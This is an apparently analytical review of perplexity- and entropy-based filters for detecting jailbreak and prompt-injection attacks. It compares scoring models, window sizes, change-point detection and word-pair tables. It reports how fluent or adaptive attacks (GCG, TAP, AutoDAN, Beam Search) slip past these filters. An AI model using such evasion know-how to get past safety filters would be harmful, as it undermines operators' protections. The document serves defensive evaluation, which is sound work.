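Three programs produced the hidden instructions. Beam Search adds random tokens to a request, while Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write fluent text. With the cut-off set for a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Flash and 68.75% on Pro, but none of the Actor Critic or TAP attacks on either model.

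The detection rates for gibberish are well below the near-perfect rates Jain and colleagues found, but the cut-off was stricter. Shi and colleagues consider even a 1% false-alarm rate high, and no model in Jain and colleagues' study got below 2.48%.

The filter did better against Beam Search attacks built on Gemma 2, a smaller open model from Google, and then used against Gemini 1.5 Pro, detecting 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 0.56%. The difference could easily be due to chance, because the samples were probably tiny. The lower rate, 68.75%, is exactly 11 out of 16, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 89%, and the unrounded version of the 90% appears to be 19 out of 21. If the difference is real, a scorer may detect attacks built on another model more easily than attacks built on itself.

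Shi and colleagues tried several window sizes and found that 20 tokens gave the best balance between detection and false alarms. With that window, the filter detected 81% of attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, with no further gain at 1%. A longer window averages out the occasional odd word in ordinary text, but it also dilutes any gibberish shorter than the window. The Beam Search attack they print as an example contains about twenty words of gibberish, enough to fill a 20-token window. Jain and colleagues had found 10 tokens best on average for suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens. The best window seems to depend on the attack, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

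The ordinary e-mails in the Gemini 1.5 tests were 1,000 spam messages, so the false-alarm rate on personal or business mail could be higher or lower. Shi and colleagues also warn that a single cut-off and window size may not suit every topic.

The filter did much worse in a later test on Gemini 2.0 with instructions hidden in calendar entries. The cut-off again allowed a 1% false alarm rate.

| Attack program | Success rate without the filter | Success rate with the filter |
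|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% |

These figures conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. For each program, Shi and colleagues report the success rate of the best single attack text, so one effective text that passes the filter is enough for a high score. Suppose a program produces ten equally effective texts and the filter has a 75% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all ten is about 6%. A filter that catches most attacks may therefore give little protection against someone who can try repeatedly.

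The drop for Actor Critic is harder to explain, because the filter should not affect fluent text. Shi and colleagues expected the filter to help only against Beam Search.

### What matched scoring requires

Matched scoring requires the protected model's probabilities for the prompt tokens. Google has them because it runs Gemini, but businesses that rent a model often can't get them.

Shi and colleagues write that the filter "might not incur extra computation" if implemented properly. However, servers often avoid processing the whole prompt. When many prompts begin with the same text, such as an operator's standing instructions, the server can store its intermediate results for that text and reuse them. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes this as common practice among companies that sell access to models and in open-source software.

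Asking for prompt probabilities can cancel that saving. According to *Differences from V0*, a guide to a newer version of vLLM, the software does not store these probabilities, so when they are requested it ignores the stored results and processes the full prompt again. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 tokens of instructions and conversation in storage and then retrieves a 300-token e-mail. The filter increases the number of tokens it has to process from 300 to 10,300, even though only the e-mail needs a score. Matched scoring does not inherently require this, since a server built for the purpose could score the 300 new tokens as it processes them.

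Matched scoring also requires the operator to reset the cut-off whenever the protected model is updated, because every update changes the scores. Even a small update can have this effect. Vicuna and Guanaco differ only in their fine-tuning, yet the same threshold rule gave one nearly twice the other's false-alarm rate on whole prompts. Shi and colleagues found that results for defenses on Gemini 1.5 often contradicted those on Gemini 2.0, and they recommend testing again on each new version. Changing the operator's standing instructions can also change the scores.

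A separate scorer avoids this work. If GPT-2 screens the prompts, the operator can replace the chatbot without changing any prompt's score. The false-alarm rate will also stay the same as long as users send the same kinds of prompts. The new chatbot may be vulnerable to different attacks, though, so the operator would still need to check that GPT-2 detects them.

Resetting the cut-off requires a fairly large sample of ordinary prompts. With 1,000 prompts, a cut-off meant to flag 1% depends on the ten highest scores, and the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.

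### Scoring the first words of the reply

A detector from 2026 uses the protected model in another way, by measuring how uncertain the model is about its own answer. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, let the model generate ten tokens and then calculate

$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i\,\big[-\log p(x_i\mid y,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\big]$$

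Here y is the prompt, x₁ to x₁₀ are the tokens of the reply, and p is the protected model's probability. The weight r_i measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes when token i is removed. The weights add up to one, so T is an average surprisal in which important tokens count for more. They reason that a safety-trained model is confident when it helps with an ordinary request or refuses a plainly harmful one, but less confident when a jailbreak pushes it into an answer that its training discouraged.

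The detector needs probabilities only for tokens that the model writes, so an operator could use it with some rented models that don't return prompt probabilities. Rubenbauer and colleagues did not test it on any such models because access costs money.

On Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, typical scores were 0.15 for ordinary prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful ones and 0.44 for jailbreaks. On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, jailbreaks scored 0.16 and ordinary prompts 0.19, so the detector could hardly distinguish them. It caught every successful jailbreak on Llama 3 but only a third of those on Vicuna.

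Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute the failure to Vicuna's weak safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation if their other figures are right. By their count, a small DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly harmful requests, compared with Vicuna's 86%, yet its scores for jailbreaks were far above those for ordinary prompts. But they counted a reply as compliant if its first ten tokens contained no refusal phrase, which probably overstates compliance for a model that begins by writing out its reasoning.

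Using the protected model itself as the screener therefore matters much more for reply uncertainty than for prompt surprisal. Five different models could all detect a gibberish suffix, because any competent model assigns gibberish a low probability. Uncertainty about a reply depends on how a model was trained to respond, so a stand-in with different safety training might not be uncertain about the same prompts.

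The false-alarm rate is the main practical problem. Rubenbauer and colleagues set the cut-off at the 75th percentile of scores for ordinary prompts, so the detector flags a quarter of ordinary prompts by design. For Llama 3, they calculated a cut-off of 0.21 from 50 prompts. In a sample of 2,000 prompts that the model had not refused, the 75th percentile was 0.34. They consider the samples similar enough to justify using 50 prompts. But a cut-off of 0.21 would probably flag about half of the larger sample, and raising it to 0.34 would miss more than a quarter of the jailbreaks. The larger sample came from a collection that includes some harmful requests, which may explain part of the difference.

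The evidence for detection is also narrow. In the main test, all 50 jailbreaks for a given model used the same template and differed only in the harmful request. A further test with 200 jailbreaks used new requests but the same templates. Neither test included GCG suffixes, so the results can't be compared directly with those for perplexity filters.

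## The same attacks scored by six models

Gibberish suffixes are too easy to detect to show which scoring model is best. All five models in Jain and colleagues' study caught nearly all of them, and the eight in Hu and colleagues' study missed none. Alshaalan and Rodrigues presented a harder test at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, using mostly fluent attacks and ordinary prompts with similar perplexity. The scorers' results differed enough to give some evidence about the effects of size, fine-tuning and model family, though other things varied along with the scorer.

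### Ordinary prompts as surprising as attacks

Alshaalan and Rodrigues used six open chat models as scorers: Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Vicuna (7 and 13 billion) and Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion). The attack pool has 1,012 prompts, each a harmful request followed by a machine-generated suffix. GCG produced 200 of the suffixes. The rest come from programs designed to produce more natural text: AutoDAN (200), AdvPrompter (312), BEAST (100) and AutoDAN-HGA (200). AutoDAN and AutoDAN-HGA are the work of different teams.

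The 1,012 ordinary prompts come in equal parts from TyDiQA, a collection of questions in many languages, and OpenOrca, a collection of instructions for chat models. For each scoring model, Alshaalan and Rodrigues computed the perplexity of the AutoDAN, AdvPrompter and BEAST prompts and sorted the values into 70 bins on a logarithmic scale. They then picked ordinary prompts that filled the bins in the same proportions, so an ordinary prompt typically has about the same perplexity as a fluent attack. As expected, whole-prompt perplexity fails to separate the two, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51 for all six scorers.

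The matching did not involve GCG or AutoDAN-HGA. The GCG prompts presumably still score high, so the total can be near 0.5 only if the AutoDAN-HGA prompts score below most of the ordinary ones.

A windowed filter can still work if an attack's surprisal is concentrated in one stretch of the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried consecutive windows of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens. Besides AUROC they report F1, the version of F2 that gives misses and false alarms equal weight:

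$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FN+FP}$$

A filter that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 when there are equal numbers of attacks and ordinary prompts, so F1 scores in the low 0.70s are poor. The table gives the AUROC for each scorer and window.

| Scorer | 1 token | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Window with the best F1 (its AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 15 (0.77) |
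| Llama-2-13B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 10 (0.78) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1 (0.85) |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 10 (0.84) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1 (0.91) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 10 (0.85) |

At their best windows, the scorers range from 0.77 to 0.91, a difference in how well they separate attacks from ordinary prompts, not in where the threshold falls. The range is probably wider for fluent attacks. If Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both rank every GCG prompt above every ordinary prompt, the other four attack families average 0.71 with Llama and 0.89 with Qwen.

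### Size, fine-tuning and family

Doubling the scorer's size made almost no difference. Averaged over the five window lengths, the larger model's AUROC is 0.01 higher for Llama 2, 0.02 higher for Vicuna and 0.02 lower for Qwen2.5. The larger model did worse in all three families with single tokens and slightly better in all three with 20-token windows. Qwen2.5's AUROC at its best window length falls from 0.91 to 0.85 with size, but this overstates the difference, since its two sizes tie with 10-token windows. The test covers only a factor of two in size, so it can't show how well a scorer a hundred times smaller than the protected model would do.

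Vicuna did better than Llama 2 at both sizes and with every window, by 0.05 on average. The two share a tokenizer, so the cause is probably their training. Both are chat models, but they were fine-tuned differently. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Meta also used reinforcement learning from human ratings on the chat version of Llama 2. The reinforcement learning may have made Llama 2's probabilities a poorer guide to ordinary text, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test this explanation. They also give no version number for Vicuna. Version 1.5 starts from Llama 2, but earlier versions start from Meta's first LLaMA models, so the pretraining may also differ.

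Qwen2.5 also beat Llama 2 with every window, by 0.07 on average. Its lead over Vicuna was 0.04 at the smaller size and 0.01 at the larger. Qwen2.5 differs from the other two families in training text, fine-tuning and tokenizer, and it is a year newer than Llama 2, so the benchmark results aren't enough to determine which of these differences helped. All six models date from 2023 and 2024.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues divided the prompts into five parts and tested on each in turn, using cut-offs chosen on the other four. The AUROC of a windowed filter usually varied between parts with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.08. Random sampling of about 200 attacks and 200 ordinary prompts would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so the parts probably contain different kinds of prompts. The differences by model size are well within this variation. Vicuna's lead over Llama 2 is suggestive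 because it appears in all ten comparisons, but those comparisons reuse the same attacks and are far from independent. The gap between Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B is the least likely to be due to chance.

The best window length also changes with the scorer. It is 15 tokens for Llama-2-7B, a single token for Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 10 tokens for the three larger models. Among windows of up to 15 tokens, the choice hardly matters for Llama-2-7B, whose F1 stays between 0.72 and 0.74. For Qwen2.5-7B, a single token gives 0.83 and the next best window gives 0.78. If an operator replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-14B and kept the one-token window, F1 would fall from 0.83 to 0.77, and retuning the window would recover about half of the loss. Windows of 20 tokens were the worst for all six scorers, although Shi and colleagues had found that length best for Gemini. Alshaalan and Rodrigues attribute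 the poor results at 20 tokens to dilution.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result for Vicuna in *Beyond AUROC*. They mainly tested detectors that read a model's internal states, and included windowed perplexity for comparison. With the cut-off set for 1% false alarms on real users' prompts, windowed perplexity caught 17.1% of attacks when Llama-2-7B did the scoring, 16.0% with Llama-3-8B, 12.3% with Mistral-7B and 8.5% with Vicuna-7B, averaged across twelve attack families.

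Most of Vicuna's deficit against Llama 2 comes from one attack family, SAA, which combines a long template with an optimized suffix. Vicuna caught 25% of the SAA prompts, while the other three scorers caught all of them. Without SAA, the averages are 9.6% for Llama 2, 8.4% for Llama 3, 7.0% for Vicuna and 4.3% for Mistral, so Vicuna is no longer last. The attack prompts also differed between models. Llama 2, for example, had 42 GCG prompts, while the others had 500 each. Vicuna's low figure may therefore reflect its set of attacks as much as its quality as a scorer.

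In the same study, whether Llama 2 or Mistral was the better scorer depended on the cut-off. Llama 2 was clearly ahead at the strict cut-off. When Tehabsim and colleagues used a looser cut-off, Mistral caught slightly more attacks than Llama 2 (35.7% against 34.3%) and raised fewer false alarms on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts (13.8% against 16.2%).

### A detector for lasting changes

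Alshaalan and Rodrigues also built their own five-step detector, CPD Online (CPD stands for change-point detection). It raises an alarm if the model becomes less certain about what comes next and stays that way.

1. The model reads the system prompt and then the user's message. At each position it has a probability for every token v in its vocabulary, and the detector computes the entropy of that prediction:

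$$H_t=-\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<t})\log p(v\mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is the average surprisal of the next token under the model's predicted distribution. An odd token doesn't affect the entropy at its own position, but it can affect later predictions.

2. The entropies over the system prompt supply a baseline. The detector takes their median, μ̂, and a measure of spread, σ̂, equal to 1.4826 times the median distance from μ̂. The factor makes σ̂ match the standard deviation when values follow a normal distribution. Medians keep a few extreme tokens from distorting the baseline.

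3. The detector standardizes each entropy in the user's message:

$$Z_t=\frac{H_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

4. It keeps a running sum that can't go below zero:

$$W_t=\max(0,\ W_{t-1}+Z_t-k),\qquad W_0=0$$

The allowance k is normally zero. A positive k makes the sum grow more slowly.

5. If the sum reaches a cut-off h, the detector raises an alarm. The prompt's score is the highest value of the sum. To estimate where the suffix begins, the detector goes back to the last token at which the sum was zero and takes the next one.

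E. S. Page proposed the running sum in 1954 for industrial quality control. Alshaalan and Rodrigues show a cut-off of 43.9 for Llama-2-7B. If every token of a suffix had an entropy one baseline unit above the median, the sum would need 44 tokens to reach that cut-off from zero. At two units above, it would need 22. One very high-entropy token might add five units, but a few low-entropy tokens after it would cancel them.

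| Scorer | F1, best window | F1, detector (k = 0) | AUROC, detector (k = 0) | F1, detector (k = −0.5) | F1, detector (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
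| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

At the standard setting, the detector's F1 is between 0.77 and 0.85, which beats the best window for five scorers and ties it for Vicuna-7B. Qwen2.5 is still ahead, but Llama 2 now has a higher AUROC than Vicuna at both sizes, so Vicuna's lead with windowed perplexity is not evidence that it is a better scorer in general.

These F1 values come with many false alarms. With Llama-2-7B, about 20% of the prompts the detector flagged were ordinary. Together with the F1 of 0.82, this implies that it caught roughly 84% of the attacks and flagged 22% of the ordinary prompts. For 15-token windows, the same calculation gives 83% of the attacks and 42% of the ordinary prompts. Even the lower false-alarm rate would be tolerable only if a flag led to a further check, as when Alshaalan and Rodrigues used the detector to decide when to call a separate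 safety classifier.

The improvement comes mainly from the running sum, not from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues also applied the sum to ordinary surprisal on Llama-2-7B, AUROC rose from 0.78 with single tokens to 0.92. With entropy, it rose from 0.71 to 0.88. They say they kept entropy because the system prompt gives it a baseline that surprisal lacks, but the model can compute surprisals for the system prompt's tokens too. The 0.92 is slightly above the best windowed result from any of the six scorers. Changing the rule that combines the token scores therefore helped about as much as replacing Llama-2-7B with Qwen2.5-7B would have.

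*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) supports the idea that the order of the values matters. It measured entropy at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that a steady trend across the tokens consistently distinguished jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, while averages over the whole prompt did so less well.

Length may account for part of the detector's success. A sum can grow larger in a long prompt, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the ordinary prompts to the attacks on perplexity but not on length. Another of their results would fit this explanation. In a separate set of prompts for Llama-2-7B, they raised the ordinary prompts' target perplexity from the level of the attacks to three times that level. The AUROC of 15-token windows fell from 0.81 to 0.67, as expected, but the detector's rose from 0.84 to 0.90. They attribute the rise to steadier entropy in ordinary prompts. But short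 texts tend to have high perplexity, so selecting prompts for high perplexity may also have selected short ones, which would have low sums. Comparing prompts of equal length would show whether length explains the rise.

The detector's advantage also disappears when the attacks are new. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left out one attack family at a time, set the cut-off on the others and tested on the missing one. Over the five families, the average F1 was 0.47 for the detector and 0.48 for the best window. (Both figures are low partly because each test set the attacks of a single family against all the ordinary prompts.)

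### Does the baseline prevent a threshold shift?

A baseline that each model computes for itself might let an operator change the scorer and keep the cut-off. In one special case it would do so perfectly. Suppose a second model's entropies are a stretched and shifted copy of the first model's, so that H′ = a + bH with b positive. The median becomes a + bμ̂ and the spread becomes bσ̂, which gives

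$$Z'_t=\frac{a+bH_t-(a+b\hat\mu)}{b\hat\sigma}=Z_t$$

Every later step is then identical, and so is the right cut-off. Plain windowed perplexity has no such correction.

Real models won't differ so neatly. Two models might predict an English system prompt with equal certainty while one predicts questions in Finnish with far less, and the baseline can't correct for that. The baseline also depends on the system prompt. Each model in the benchmark had its own standard system prompt, so differences between baselines reflect the texts as well as the models. An operator who rewrote the system prompt would change the score of every user's message, even if the model's predictions for those messages stayed the same. Some system prompts are also short. The standard one for Qwen2.5 is two brief sentences, which give a rough estimate of the median and a rougher one of the spread.

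Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned h separately for each model and did not try one model's value on another, so they did not directly test a shared cut-off. Their results for different values of k suggest that one would work badly. When k went from −0.5 to 0.5, F1 fell by 0.14 for Vicuna-7B and 0.16 for Vicuna-13B, but by only 0.01 or 0.02 for the Qwen2.5 models, even though h could be retuned each time. The change should have affected all six models about equally if their standardized entropies behaved alike. The baseline may well reduce the threshold shift between models, but it's unlikely to remove it. *TERM* (2026), which compares six warning signals, including next-token entropy, on three models, still calibrates the alert threshold separately for each model.

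A baseline taken from the system prompt also doesn't adjust when users start sending different prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set cut-offs for windowed perplexity on 200 curated instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms, and then applied them to two collections of real users' prompts. All four scorers had false-alarm rates between 12% and 17%. With so few calibration prompts, chance alone might push a rate to about 9%, but not to 12%. An operator who changes the scorer and resets the cut-off on prompts unlike those users send can therefore get about three times the intended false alarms.

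### Each scorer had its own ordinary prompts

The six AUROCs aren't directly comparable, because the models can't all have scored the same ordinary prompts. The matching relied on each model's own perplexities. The attacks probably were the same for every model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues write that they used "the same user messages" for all six, and they give one set of counts for the attack families. Nothing in their appendices contradicts this. When they varied the perplexity of the ordinary prompts there, they kept the attack pool fixed and resampled only the ordinary prompts for each model.

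The matching probably hides part of the difference between good and bad predictors. Suppose Qwen2.5 predicts questions in Korean much better than Llama 2 does. In deployment, Qwen2.5 would have the advantage that fewer of those questions cross the cut-off. In the benchmark, the matching removes this advantage by replacing those questions with other prompts to which Qwen2.5 assigns the same perplexity as fluent attacks. The benchmark then compares only how unevenly surprisal is spread within attacks and within ordinary prompts. An operator also cares about the overall level, because users send the same messages whichever model does the scoring.

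The choice of ordinary prompts can matter as much as the choice of scorer. The AUROC of the 15-token filter on Llama-2-7B fell by 0.14 when only the ordinary prompts changed, which equals the full range across the six scorers at their best windows. Some of Qwen2.5-7B's lead could come from its sample of ordinary prompts, but the other scorers may equally have had easier prompts, which would make its real lead larger.

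Each model screened prompts only for itself, so the study covers six of the 36 possible pairings. This gap matters little for the scores, which depend on the protected model only through the system prompt. It matters more for deciding which attacks to count, because the benchmark includes all 1,012 for every model, whether or not they would succeed against it. If only the most fluent suffixes work against Qwen2.5-14B, a screen could have a good average and still miss most of them. The benchmark's description also doesn't name the models used to build the attacks, so readers can't tell whether a scorer does better on attacks built on itself or on another model.

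A full comparison would need one pool of ordinary prompts, one pool of attacks, and a record of which attacks succeed against which protected models. *LatentBreak* (2025) comes closer, with thirteen scorers. In its tests, the protected model was often not the best scorer of its own prompts, and a scorer fine-tuned for robustness did best overall.

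## A table of word-pair counts against the protected model itself

A scorer can be a table of how often each token follows each other token in ordinary text, rather than a neural network. Valentyn Boreiko and colleagues built such a table in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (ICML 2025) and compared it with using Llama-2-7B to score its own prompts. Simulated attackers who knew which filter they faced succeeded equally often against both, but needed more computation against the model's own scores. Boreiko and colleagues think this extra computation is misleading, while Jain and colleagues had argued two years earlier that increasing the computation an attacker needs is valuable.

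The table was primarily a tool for measuring how natural attack prompts look. Attack programs differ in the naturalness of their prompts and in how much computation they use, so their published success rates are hard to compare. Boreiko and colleagues wanted to hold every program to the same standard of naturalness. A table of counts allows this because it stays the same whichever chatbot it protects, whereas a standard based on a neural model's perplexity would change with the model.

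### How the table scores a prompt

Boreiko and colleagues counted neighboring tokens in a trillion tokens of text, from a public collection that includes web pages, code, scientific papers and books. Let C(a) be the number of times token a occurs, and C(a,b) the number of times token b comes directly after it. The table's probability for b after a is

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{C(a,b)+1}{C(a)+V}$$

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The simpler estimate C(a,b)/C(a) would give zero probability to any pair missing from the trillion tokens. The pair's surprisal would then be infinite, and a single new combination would block a prompt. Adding one to every pair count prevents this, and adding V to the denominator makes the probabilities after each token sum to one. Statisticians call this add-one smoothing. It hardly changes the probabilities of common pairs.

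The filter scores windows of eight tokens, which contain seven pairs:

$$B(t_1,\dots,t_8)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=2}^{8}-\log P(t_i\mid t_{i-1})\right)$$

The table's score is a form of windowed perplexity that predicts each token from only the one before it. The cut-off is 38,276, or 10.55 nats per pair. It wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, a far lower false-alarm rate than any in Jain and colleagues' study, though the rate can be quite different in other languages.

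Suppose V is 32,000, the size of Llama 2's vocabulary, and each word in "please send the report before noon on Friday" is one token. The counts are invented.

| Pair | Count of first token | Count of pair | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| please, send | 40 million | 400,000 | 4.6 |
| send, the | 50 million | 5 million | 2.3 |
| the, report | 40 billion | 40 million | 6.9 |
| report, before | 100 million | 200,000 | 6.2 |
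| before, noon | 300 million | 300,000 | 6.9 |
| noon, on | 10 million | 500,000 | 3.0 |
| on, Friday | 6 billion | 12 million | 6.2 |

The surprisals average 5.2 nats, so the perplexity is about 175 and the window passes easily. If the last token never follows "on" in the trillion tokens, the surprisal of the last pair rises to 22.5 nats and the perplexity to about 1,800, but the window still passes.

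For a window of gibberish, suppose that each of the first seven tokens occurs 20 million times but each pair occurs only 50 times. Every pair then has a probability of 51 in 20,032,000, which gives the window a perplexity of about 393,000, ten times the cut-off.

The cut-off of 38,276 is high enough to admit the strangest ordinary prompts, such as those with part numbers or fragments of code, but it still excludes most random strings. A scorer that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would have a lower perplexity, 32,000, on any text. Randomly drawn tokens have a higher perplexity than that under the table, because their mean surprisal is their entropy (log 32,000, or 10.4 nats) plus the divergence between the uniform distribution and the table's. This divergence is probably large, since most random pairs are rare in real text.

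With this vocabulary, the table has at most about a billion entries, and scoring a prompt takes a couple of lookups per pair. An operator can see which pairs caused a rejection and how often each occurred in the source text. A neural scorer can also identify the improbable tokens, but nobody can trace their probabilities back to a count.

### Two filters with the same success rate

The tests that gave near-perfect detection in 2023 used attacks designed without regard to the filter. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits work on adversarial examples by Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that a defense needs to be tested against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) tested 12 defenses this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* and found that none was robust.

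Boreiko and colleagues took the same approach. They used 50 harmful requests and set each filter's cut-off to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts.

| | No filter | Pair table | Llama 2's own windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity cut-off | none | 38,276 | 5,000 |
| Attack success rate | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Attacker's median computation (operations) | not compared | 5.17 × 10¹⁶ | 2.34 × 10¹⁷ |

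The attacks obtained an answer to 45 of the 50 requests without a filter and to 31 with each filter. This drop is too large to be chance, so both filters helped. They may not be equally effective, though, because with only 50 requests, the true success rates against them could differ by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

The attackers also got fewer search steps against self-scoring than against the table, so with equal steps they might have beaten self-scoring more than 62% of the time. Having fewer steps also reduced the computation they used against self-scoring, but the implementation did not cache intermediate results for self-scoring, which probably increased it. The measured ratio of 4.5 between the computation used in the two attacks could therefore be too high or too low.

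The result is encouraging for operators who can't get the protected model's probabilities, because a crude table of word-pair counts, which has nothing in common with a neural network, did as well as the protected model at the same false-alarm rate. The two cut-offs differ by a factor of nearly eight, however, so an operator who switched scorers would have to reset the cut-off.

Attackers who knew about the filter did much worse in 2023. When Jain and colleagues let the attacker adapt, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. The adapted attacks succeeded about as rarely as the same requests with no attack string. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the weakness of automated text search, and warned that it "may rapidly change".

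Part of the difference probably comes from better search programs. But Jain and colleagues' filters also raised far more false alarms, and a stricter filter is harder to pass. The protected models were different too. Running the newer attacks against the older, stricter cut-offs would show how much of the change is due to the attackers.

### What a low score from the table guarantees

Boreiko and colleagues found that pair perplexity correlates with Llama 2's perplexity on natural text and is higher on most texts, so it acts as an upper bound. The identity for mean surprisal would suggest these higher values. The entropy term is the same for both scorers, but the table's predictions diverge more from real text because they use only the previous token, while Llama 2 can use all the preceding ones.

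When the bound holds, a low score from the table guarantees a low score from the model:

$$L(x)\le B(x)\ \text{ and }\ B(x)\le c\quad\Rightarrow\quad L(x)\le c$$

L is Llama 2's perplexity and B is the table's. This gives only a weak guarantee for using the table as a substitute at the cut-offs in the experiment. A prompt that passes the table has a Llama 2 perplexity of at most 38,276, but the model's own filter rejects anything above 5,000. A prompt that passes the table with a Llama 2 perplexity between those values would fail the model's filter. To guarantee that every prompt passing the table also passes the model's filter, an operator would have to lower the table's cut-off to 5,000, which would flag more ordinary prompts.

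The implication also holds in only one direction, because a pair with a high score from the table may be rare in general but obvious in context. If a user has already mentioned a colleague with an unusual surname, Llama 2 will predict the surname much more easily the second time, while the table will give the pair the same score as before.

The larger problem is that the bound describes natural text, which attackers don't have to produce. For attacks adapted to the table, the median pair perplexity was 36,045, just under the cut-off, but the median Llama 2 perplexity was 56,338. The bound therefore failed on the prompts that the filter is meant to catch. A correlation measured on ordinary text isn't evidence that two scorers are interchangeable once attackers have adapted to one of them.

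The median of 56,338 is eleven times the self-scoring cut-off, so if both scores cover the same eight-token windows, self-scoring would have rejected at least half of the attacks adapted to the table. An operator could run both filters, which would slightly increase false alarms (to at most 0.2% if each flags 0.1%). But running both would help only while the attacker had adapted to just one. The bound also doesn't establish whether the table would catch attacks adapted to self-scoring, since text with low Llama 2 perplexity can still have high pair perplexity.

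### Does a more expensive attack make anyone safer?

Boreiko and colleagues argue that the extra computation needed to attack self-scoring gives a false sense of robustness. Their success rates support this, since the attacker used more computation but got the same result. The added cost would also deter few attackers. On a data-center processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the median attack on the table would take about two minutes and cost 11 cents, and the median attack on self-scoring would take about ten minutes and cost 49 cents.

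Research on image classifiers usually limits how much an attacker may alter a picture, on the theory that people would notice a larger change. Nobody inspects most of the text sent to chatbots, so Jain and colleagues proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead. At the time, attacks on language models required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. Jain and colleagues argued that a defense that "dramatically increases this budget" would be valuable even if it could not stop every attack.

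The two positions are closer than they look. Jonas Geiping co-wrote both papers, and a 2024 workshop version of the later one, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, treated the attacker's computation as a second limit alongside perplexity. Jain and colleagues also wrote of a dramatic increase, and a factor of 4.5 is not dramatic. A reader can accept their principle and still conclude that self-scoring did not increase the attacker's computation enough to matter here.

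However, the principle has a weakness that better measurements of today's attacks can't remove. An experiment measures how much computation one attack program used, and a better program might use less. The measurement is therefore an upper limit on what the most efficient attack would use, while a defender needs a lower limit. Jain and colleagues recognized this and listed as an open problem whether anyone could prove a minimum amount of computation for attacking a given defense. Without such a proof, a high measurement may only mean that nobody has written the efficient version yet. The missing cache in the self-scoring test is a small example of this.

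#### Keeping the scorer secret

The other part of Jain and colleagues' case is about secrecy. They call an attack "white-box" if the attacker knows every part of the defense and "gray-box" if key parts, such as the detection model, are hidden. They consider white-box robustness an aspiration and gray-box robustness the practical goal. They note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret model parameters. An attacker who has a chatbot's parameters could also retrain it to stop refusing, so they would not need a jailbreak.

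That last point applies to the comparison on Llama 2, whose parameters are public. The white-box test measures how the filters perform when secrecy has failed, but it can't measure what secrecy adds. The best available hint of that is the median Llama 2 perplexity of 56,338, because those attackers had adapted to the table and not to self-scoring. If a defender had secretly been using self-scoring, most of the attackers' work would have been wasted.

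Matched scoring may also have an advantage over the table when the protected model is unreleased, because outsiders can't compute that model's scores exactly. They can approximate the table, since anyone with enough public text can count pairs, and the counts for common pairs will be similar in any large sample. A test on Llama 2 could not show this advantage. The size of the advantage depends on whether attacks adapted to one model's scores also pass another's, which Jain and colleagues left as an open question.

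#### What would settle the dispute

Tests of whole systems show that attacks can become much slower without any system becoming secure. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general-purpose jailbreak for one of two leading systems released six months apart, and more than seven hours for the other. They eventually defeated every system they tested. The institute still values the delay because it gives society time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The improvement followed several added layers of protection, so it supports making attacks harder in general but not using perplexity filters in particular.

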